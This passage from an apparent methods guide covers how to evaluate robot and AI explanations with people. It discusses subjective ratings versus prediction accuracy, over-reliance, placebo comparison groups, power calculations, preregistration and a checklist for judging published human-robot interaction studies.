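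None of the study's questions had a right answer. The versions with route information, including the one people rated highest, sometimes announced turns that didn't exist. Both blind or visually impaired participants said the robot's definite wording made them trust it, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But a language model can announce a false turn just as definitely as a real one. The researchers could have paused before each junction and asked participants which way the robot would go, or recorded whether people began to turn when it announced a turn by mistake.

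Ratings are still the right way to answer some questions. Sighted participants found the talkative version excessive, while the blind or visually impaired participants didn't complain of overload. Young and colleagues suggest that the blind or visually impaired participants may have needed the frequent messages. Only people's opinions could have revealed this difference, which is also a reason not to treat sighted people in eye masks as substitutes for blind users.

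Ratings are a poor guide to which explanation works best. In an online study, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They wrote the car's actual rules as a decision tree, a paragraph, a simplified and neatly laid-out text, and program code. Participants watched four short clips, predicted what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence. They then repeated the predictions with one of the explanations in front of them.

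The main score combined accuracy with confidence. Let c be a person's confidence in an answer, from 0.2 to 1, and let δ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The score is

(sum of c × δ after the explanation) − (sum of c × δ before it)

Someone who first answers wrongly with confidence 0.8 and then correctly with confidence 0.6 gains 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4 on that question. Someone who stays wrong but becomes more confident loses points, as they should, because a confident mistake is more dangerous.

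People with the decision tree got about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with either text, and they did better on the combined score than people with the simplified text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the code, so a developer who relied only on ratings would have chosen an explanation that was worse for predicting the car. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the formats. The tree's advantage shrank for people with little experience of computer science, so a developer shouldn't assume that it suits everyone.

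### Whether explanations change what people do

A person can correctly predict what a robot will do and still not step in when it goes wrong. To find out whether explanations affect behaviour, researchers can measure reliance (how often people follow the robot's advice), intervention (how well they correct the robot) or team performance (how well the person and the robot do the job together).

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) measured reliance and team performance in an early online experiment with 140 people. Each person completed three missions with a simulated robot, searching eight buildings in each. The robot scanned each building and reported it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game, and the mission started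 again.

Some people worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. In each group, some robots gave only a verdict. Others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or listed what the camera, microphone and chemical sensor had picked up. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
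|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

Results for the verdict-only robot differed significantly from those for the other two in missions, decisions, trust and self-rated understanding, but not in advice followed. Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right, probably because people had little need to question it.

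This is good evidence that the added information helped people do the job, but much weaker evidence that they understood the robot, because Wang and colleagues only asked people whether they understood it. The confidence level did not show how the robot worked, yet people who saw it rated their understanding at 5.51. They could have done well with a simple rule, such as ignoring any verdict with confidence below 75%. That would be enough for someone searching buildings, but not for someone who had to repair the robot, because only the sensor readings could identify the camera as the source of the errors.

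The self-ratings depended little on explanation. In the verdict-only groups, people rated their understanding at 5.82 when the robot was always right and 3.66 when it was faulty, although both robots gave them only a verdict. People apparently felt they understood a robot when it worked. If so, the staff at El Carme might have felt surer about their robot simply because it kept patrolling.

People often have to watch a robot while doing something else, and an explanation might help them judge when they can safely look away. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested this by measuring neglect tolerance, a person's willingness to do their own task while a robot works by itself. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a large map divided into squares. They had to press a button if it entered a certain type of square,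 such as one showing a comet. The researchers told half of them that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares.

Each person did three trials of about a minute, with one error early in the trial, one late, or none. Over the whole experiment, the explanation made no significant difference to how people played, how quickly they reported errors or how much they trusted the robot. But in the first two trials, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost less often. By the third trial, the groups performed about the same. The explanation's effect changed significantly across trials, although the difference between groups was not significant in any single trial. If the benefit is real, it lasted about two minutes, by which time everyone had learned the same thing by watching.

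Paying less attention to a robot is an improvement only if the robot is reliable. The explanation in this study was untrue, because the robot followed a fixed path that the experimenter had chosen and wasn't avoiding anything. Rosenthal and Carter acknowledge that such an explanation could lead people to assume there would be no errors. The explanation doesn't seem to have done any harm here, because people in both groups reported errors quickly and accurately. But each run contained at most one error, and people could slow down in Snake without losing. In a more demanding task, people who paid more attention to the game might have missed errors.

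People can also use an explanation to correct a robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns to carry a mug from people's demonstrations. If people keep the mug upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the demonstrators weren't thinking about it. The researchers' method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and has the robot name them, for instance by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

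Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed what it had learned by moving the mug itself. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. Everyone knew from the start that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The researchers then trained the robot on the new demonstrations and measured how much closer it came to these aims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot's score rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it showed its own attempt.

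The difference is highly significant, but the explanation alone didn't produce it. After naming a feature, the software gave the new demonstrations more weight on that feature, on the assumption that people were attending to it. When Merker and colleagues used this weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the robot slightly worse (−0.017). Most of the benefit seems to have come from using information about what people were attending to, rather than from clearly better demonstrations.

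People did act differently, though. After an explanation, they mostly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, and their handling of the other features varied more. After watching the robot's attempt, they often misidentified the problem. Yet five people preferred watching the robot and five preferred the explanation, and the two conditions were about equally tiring. The robot always named the right feature in this experiment. If it had named the wrong one, it would presumably have drawn people's attention away from the real problem just as effectively.

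### Detecting over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a robot's decision when it is wrong, or not stepping in when somebody should. Explanations can make it worse. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people received recommendations from an AI system. Those who also saw explanations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even when they were wrong. People and the AI together still did better than the AI alone, so researchers could not have detected the over-reliance from the team's score alone.

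The share of advice that people follow can also be misleading. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people followed the faulty robot's advice more often when it explained itself (84.6% when it gave its confidence level, 74.2% when it gave no explanation). They may have trusted it too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. Whenever people choose between two options, the published figures are enough to tell which happened.

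Let e be the share of the robot's advice that is wrong, c the share of all its advice that people follow, and a the share of their decisions that are correct. Let w be the share of wrong advice they follow, and r the share of right advice they follow. People follow advice in two ways, and they make correct decisions by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

c = (1 − e)r + ew

a = (1 − e)r + e(1 − w)

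Subtracting the second line from the first gives c − a = e(2w − 1), and therefore

w = 1/2 + (c − a) / 2e

According to Wang and colleagues, 16.7% of the robot's decisions were wrong. The share of wrong advice that people followed, w, is then 0.5 + (0.742 − 0.719)/0.334, or about 57%, for the group that heard only verdicts. It is about 28% for the group with confidence levels and about 34% for the group with sensor readings. The share of right advice that people followed was about 78%, 96% and 91% in the same three groups. These estimates are rough because they assume that every group faced errors at the same rate, although people had to search some buildings again after failed missions. They suggest that the explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found.

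The type of explanation may account for the difference. When the faulty camera disagreed with the other sensors, the robot's confidence fell, so the explanation included a warning when people needed one. A fluent sentence justifying the robot's choice gives no such warning. A reasoning trace on a robot's screen might or might not provide one, depending on whether the text changes when the robot is about to fail.

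To detect over-reliance, a test must therefore include cases in which the robot is wrong and gives its usual explanation. Participants also need some way to notice the error, such as a photograph or a view of the robot. Otherwise, their acceptance shows only that they had no alternative. Another group must see the same errors without explanations. Researchers should report separately how often each group accepted wrong decisions and how often it accepted right ones. It also helps to measure how well people do without the robot, since advice that is often wrong can still leave them better off than working alone.

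*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) is a useful model for choosing the errors. Its 160 participants judged an AI system that answers questions about pictures. The researchers used only pictures for which the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. They showed explanations to half the participants, then asked everyone whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials. Because the researchers knew what had caused each failure, they could check whether explanations led people to credit the system with an ability it had lost. A robot study could do the equivalent by covering one sensor and checking which participants notice.

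At El Carme, the researchers could have staff answer alerts set off by trolleys in doorways, some with the "explain me more" button and some without. The phone app already asks staff to mark each alert they answer as true or false, so the researchers could use those marks to check whether nurses who know the door rule handle false alerts better than nurses who don't. Gebellí and colleagues leave the effect of understanding on performance to future research.

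Researchers could also have the phone show the picture first and ask the nurse to decide whether the door is closed before it displays the robot's verdict. This resembles a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues proposed three kinds to reduce over-reliance. Asking first would also let researchers record what each nurse would have decided without the robot's verdict, though a busy nurse might resent the extra step.

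Staged alerts would not reveal the over-reliance that matters most on a ward like this, which happens when the robot raises no alert, as with the three falls it missed. A nurse who believes the robot watches every patient continuously may look into rooms less often. The researchers could count how often staff check on patients on their own initiative before the robot arrives and again after several weeks with it. They could also ask staff, when they decide not to check, where they think the robot is.

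## Running the study and judging a published one

Counting how often staff look into rooms before and after a robot arrives takes months and requires a ward's cooperation. Most researchers will run smaller studies, and what they can conclude will depend on whom they recruit, where they test participants and what they compare.

Many published studies are weak on these points. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. Most of the studies fell short on reproducibility, on discussing their limitations, or on comparing the explanation with a baseline or a placebo. Their participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and settings. (The 607 papers are nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, which supports the suspicion that Suh's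 search terms missed many user studies.)

### Participants

The best participants are the people who make the decision the explanation is meant to support, such as the ward staff at El Carme.

Such people are scarce. El Carme had too few staff to split into groups and compare. Researchers could add other wards that use the same robot. They could also ask nurses from other hospitals to judge recorded alerts, though these nurses would have the professional knowledge without the experience with this robot.

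Staff also talk to each other, so if half the nurses on a ward have the "explain me more" button, they may tell the rest about the path search. Researchers can reduce this by giving the button to whole wards or shifts, but the strength of the evidence then depends mostly on the number of wards or shifts rather than the number of nurses.

Online volunteers are cheap and plentiful, and they suit general questions, such as whether people apply a rule better from a sentence or a diagram, but they are a poor substitute for operators. Peters and Carman argue that people may need different explanations, so a sample must be large enough to represent the population researchers want to generalise to. But even a large sample of online volunteers lacks operators' experience, such as knowing what a ward is like at night.

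Volunteers' reports of their expertise may not predict how well they perform. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to online workers and found no sign that self-rated skill was related to performance. A researcher who needs experienced participants should test their expertise.

Some answers in online studies may come from AI. Blakely (2025) reports in *AI bots 'can pass as humans in online political surveys'* that Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College found that AI bots can pass as careful human respondents in online surveys. How often this happens is less clear. In a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as containing AI-written text, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, which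 recruits online participants, paid for the study and built the detector.

This kind of contamination would probably raise scores most in the group with the explanation, because a language model can easily apply a written rule to a written description of a doorway. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to design tasks that make using AI difficult or unattractive. Testing people in person avoids the problem.

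### Setting

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. An application-grounded evaluation has the intended users, or other experts in the field, do the real task or part of it. A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special expertise, a simplified task that keeps the essentials of the real one. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation on a formal proxy for its quality, such as how few rules it contains.

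At El Carme, an application-grounded study would observe nurses answering alerts during a shift. A human-grounded one could show volunteers photographs of doorways and ask which would set off an alert. A functionally grounded one might count the words in the sentence behind the button.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim that the button helps nurses need to test it with nurses and alerts. If they claim only that people generally find one format easier to apply than another, they can use volunteers and photographs, and the simpler task makes it easier to control everything else. Functional scores are most appropriate for a type of explanation that people have already shown they can use, or for a method that isn't mature enough to test on people.

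Researchers often assume a type of explanation has passed that test when it hasn't. In the capture-the-flag study, for instance, participants were no better at judging decision trees correctly than raw formulas.

A study with people can use recordings, virtual reality or a physical robot. Video is a cheap way to plan a live study. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) compared people's ratings of a baseline robot with ratings of one that used body language and speech, and estimated that a study would need only 22 people to detect the difference. Separating the effects of body language and speech would take 6,902 people, so that question needs a different design. These estimates apply only to ratings, so a researcher planning a test of understanding needs a pilot with questions that have right answers.

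Virtual reality lets researchers share the same scene with other teams, but the robot in it may not be making decisions. According to *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of such work in social robotics, many of the robots are still prototypes with scripted dialogue that a hidden person controls. That is acceptable for studying how people react to a robot, but it makes no sense for testing whether they understand its reasoning, because the right answers would depend on the hidden person's choices.

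People's starting attitudes may differ too. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, 2023) cites a literature review in which trust in physical robots usually started low and grew with experience, while trust in software without a body usually started high and fell. An explanation that usefully reassures people about a robot in the room might therefore make them overconfident about the same robot on a screen.

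Studies can be run live in public places. For *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà put a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, where it tried to attract passers-by. It chose whom to greet with a fixed rule that combined how confidently it had detected a person with how engaged that person seemed. Anyone who came over could read on its tablet about a decision it had just made, then predict what it would do if another person were there. The researchers asked only one test question because they were interrupting people's day. They collected no personal details, but most participants were probably science and engineering students, so the sample was probably not typical of the public.

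### Comparison groups and placebo explanations

A score means little without a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what a gain shows. If the comparison group sees no explanation, a gain may come from the explanation's content or only from having something extra to read. Extra reading may make people look at the scene for longer or take the task more seriously.

A placebo explanation separates these possibilities. It looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision. For the El Carme alert, it might be "The robot sent this alert because its door check gave a positive result", while the real explanation would be that the robot found no path into the room. The two should be the same length and appear in the same place at the same moment.

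*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared real explanations with placebos in an experiment with 189 online participants, 63 in each of three groups. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group also saw a real explanation from an AI assistant, and another saw a placebo. In one case, the placebo said that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run, which the answer already implied. The real explanation said that a person with a long life should file later to increase the monthly payments. All participants then did ten more cases without help.

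On the final cases, people who had read real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for people who had read nothing. The placebo group did significantly worse than the group with real explanations and, by a formal test of similarity, about the same as the group that had read nothing. But the two groups with an assistant were equally satisfied with it, so measuring satisfaction alone would not have distinguished the real explanations from the placebo.

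Shymanski's team had expected any explanation to satisfy people more than none, but the placebo group was no more satisfied with its practice session than the group without explanations. Satisfaction depended more on how well people did. Those who made smaller errors were more satisfied, whichever text they had read (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39). When a study reports that an explanation raised satisfaction, the cause may therefore have been an easy task.

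Writing a placebo that gives no information is harder than it looks. For example, "its sensors found no way through" would reveal El Carme's rule. Researchers can check a placebo by asking a few people what they learned from it. They should test placebos with recorded or staged alerts, not in real emergencies, because a nurse on duty needs the best information available.

It can also help to compare the explanation with a plain description of the action, which is easy to write and nearly as strict a comparison as a placebo. Love and colleagues gave their comparison group the sentence "I tried to get Person A to talk to me" and gave another group the same sentence with a reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing with explanations written by people, which at El Carme might mean a minute with a colleague who knows the robot. If the colleague's explanations work much better than the button's,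 the button's could be improved.

Every extra group needs more participants, so researchers have to decide which claim matters most. If they claim that the content of their explanation helps people, they should compare the explanation with a placebo. A hospital deciding whether to pay for the button only needs to compare it with what nurses have now.

### Choosing the measure

Researchers can reuse a questionnaire from earlier work or write their own questions. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues found problems with the existing questionnaires. Many come from work on software that classifies medical images or decides on loans, so they don't cover robot behavior such as interrupting people or pointing at things while explaining. Trust questionnaires often include items that don't fit the experiment or that an explanation couldn't change, and there are so many different trust questionnaires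 that results are hard to compare.

The survey also warns that neither users' opinions nor their performance can show whether an explanation is faithful. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the robot, such as the intervention test.

Other work on explainable AI also lacks common measures. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 user studies and found that researchers had measured 30 different qualities. Only 19 of the studies used an evaluation method that another study in the review also used. The review excluded robots and chatbots that explain their own actions. Gebellí, Pramanick and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, focused on robots in a systematic review of how researchers measure understanding.

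Two robot studies show why the measure matters. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people rated two versions of a robot's eyes on a six-item scale of how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was processing. The new version scored 4.9 and the plain one 3.42, and the difference was large and statistically significant. In *CoRI* (2025), 16 people worked with a robot that touched them and told them what it was about to do. They rated statements such as "I understood what the robot was going to do".

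Both studies made sensible comparisons, and *CoRI* included both a scripted version of the robot's speech and silence. But their ratings measure only subjective understanding. *CoRI* could have tested objective understanding by pausing before a movement and asking participants which part of the body the arm would approach.

### How many people and how many questions

Most studies of this kind are small. *SPHERE* (2025) surveyed 39 papers that evaluated systems in which people work with AI, and only five had more than 30 participants. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) quotes a count in which the median user study at leading conferences on human–computer interaction had 20 participants.

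An invented example shows what a study with such numbers can detect. Researchers test whether an explanation of a pavement delivery robot's software helps people predict what the robot will do. Each participant answers ten four-option questions, such as whether the robot will wait, turn left, turn right or go straight on at a blocked kerb. People average 4.5 correct answers without the explanation and 6.0 with it, or 0.27 and 0.47 after the usual correction for guessing. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, is 2.0 in both groups.

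Let σ be that standard deviation, δ the true gain, and n the number of people in each group. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

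δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

With σ = 2.0 and δ = 1.5, n is about 28 per group, or 56 people in total. If the explanation adds only one correct answer instead of one and a half, each group needs about 63. Halving the gain quadruples the number of people needed, so researchers should plan for the smallest gain that would matter to an operator. They should also recruit a few extra people, because some participants will drop out.

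With the median sample of 20 people, or ten per group, the researchers would detect the gain of 1.5 less than 40% of the time. An observed gain would have to be at least about 1.9 to reach significance, so any significant gain would exaggerate the true one. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports a similar problem. A calculation made after the experiment showed that, with 25 participants, it had only a 41% chance of clearly supporting one of its hypotheses.

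Suppose the delivery-robot study has 28 people in each group and adds a third group that reads a placebo and averages 5.8 correct answers. Without the placebo group, the researchers would have reported that their explanation added 1.5 correct answers. Compared with the placebo, it added 0.2, so 1.3 of the 1.5 might have come from having any text to read.

The content may still have been useful. With 28 people per group, the 95% margin on a difference is a little over one question, so the real explanation could be anywhere from about 0.9 of a question worse than the placebo to 1.3 better. Detecting a true gain of 0.2 would take nearly 1,600 people per group, and few operators would care about a gain that small. The researchers can still conclude that people who read something did better than people who read nothing, but not that they did better because they understood the robot's software.

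They should also check whether the placebo contains useful information. Shymanski's placebos didn't improve performance, so a gain of 1.3 from an empty text would be surprising. Readers of "The robot waits because its safety system requires it" would learn that the robot tends to wait, which might help them answer an extra question or two correctly.

Asking each person more questions can partly make up for having fewer people. Scores vary because people know different amounts and because each answer involves some luck. In the example, luck accounts for more than half of the variation, and asking more questions reduces its effect. The table gives the number of people needed in each group to detect the same gain of 15 percentage points, assuming all the questions are equally hard.

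| Questions per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 174 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 16 |

The benefit of asking each participant more questions levels off after about 20, because the differences between people remain and participants get tired. The questions also need to cover varied situations. Ten questions about kerbs, crossings, dogs and narrow gates are a better test of whether people understand the robot than ten about the same blocked kerb, which only show whether they understand what it does there.

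The hallway study by Love and colleagues had 92 participants but asked each only one question. Its strengths included a real robot, random assignment, a fair comparison group and a stated power calculation. The researchers scored a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and "I don't know" as 0. People who got only a description averaged 0.06, those who also got the reason averaged 0.23, and those who were also told what would have changed the robot's decision averaged 0.03. Love and colleagues report that giving the reason significantly improved predictions and that the extra information cancelled the benefit.

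Based on the published averages and standard deviations, about 14 of 30 people answered correctly when given the description, 16 of 31 when given the reason, and 13 of 31 when given the additional information. Differences of two or three people could easily arise by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the statistically significant results. The study is a good model for testing people with a live robot, but it is weak evidence that the explanations worked.

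Testing each person many times can create the opposite mistake. In *CoRI*, 16 participants did 18 trials each, and an analysis that treated the 288 trials as independent observations would make the results look far more certain than they are. Giving every participant every version of the robot reduces the number of people needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. This works for voices or displays but badly for rules, since a nurse who has read about the path search can't forget it before the next condition.

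### An analysis plan fixed in advance

Researchers make many small decisions when they analyse a study, such as whom to exclude and whether "I don't know" counts as wrong. If they make these decisions after seeing the results, they may unintentionally choose whatever makes the explanation look best. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they know the results. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that some researchers in human–computer interaction have been recommending it.

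In Shymanski's pension experiment, whether the main result was significant depended on how the team scored the answers. They scored the same answers by average error in years and by the bonus payments people earned, which fell with each year of error and reached zero at four years. Real explanations were significantly better than no explanation when measured by bonus (p = 0.036) but not by average error (p = 0.073). The paper gives both results in full, but its abstract says that the group with real explanations significantly outperformed the others. Naming one main measure in advance would have settled which result counted.

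In a plan for the delivery robot study, the researchers would state the main measure (the number of correct predictions out of ten) and the main comparison (real explanation against placebo). They would also state the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone, and how they will analyze cases where the robot makes a mistake, which need separate scores. Three groups allow three comparisons, and a researcher who reports whichever is significant has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The researchers can still report anything they notice later if they label it as unplanned.

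*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but the project reproduced only 36%. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) compared research practices in human–robot interaction with those in fields where results had often failed to replicate, and warned that the field's user studies may have the same problem.

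### Questions for judging a published case study

Readers rarely have the raw data, but they can find most of these flaws in the paper, usually in the methods section and the example questions. Which flaws matter depends on what the paper claims.

| Question | Flaw it exposes | How the flaw shows in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test the claim that people can understand the robot? | Understanding is only asserted | "Explainable" or "interpretable" in the title, but no participants |
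| Did the researchers check the explanation against the robot's behaviour? | People may have learned a false account | No experiment that changes the scene or the reasoning trace, and an answer key taken from the explanation |
| Who took part? | The sample can't stand in for the operators | Students or online workers in the methods, "users" or "staff" in the conclusion |
| Did the questions have right answers? | The study measured confidence or satisfaction | Only agreement scales, such as 1 to 7 |
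| Could people answer without understanding the robot? | The explanation or common sense gave the answers away | Example questions that repeat the explanation's wording, or a high score in the group without it |
| What did the comparison group see? | Any text might have produced the gain | Only a "no explanation" group, or the same people before and after |
| Were there enough people and questions? | The result may be chance | No reason given for the sample size, a few people with many trials each, or "no difference" reported from a small sample |
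| Did people see the robot make mistakes? | People may approve whatever it does | One overall accuracy figure, with no separate score for faulty cases |
| Did the researchers choose the main result in advance? | They may have picked the best of several | No registered plan, several measures, and an abstract that mentions only the significant ones |
| Does the conclusion stay within the test? | The study claims more than it tested | One robot and one task in the methods, "robots" in general in the conclusion, and no discussion of limitations |
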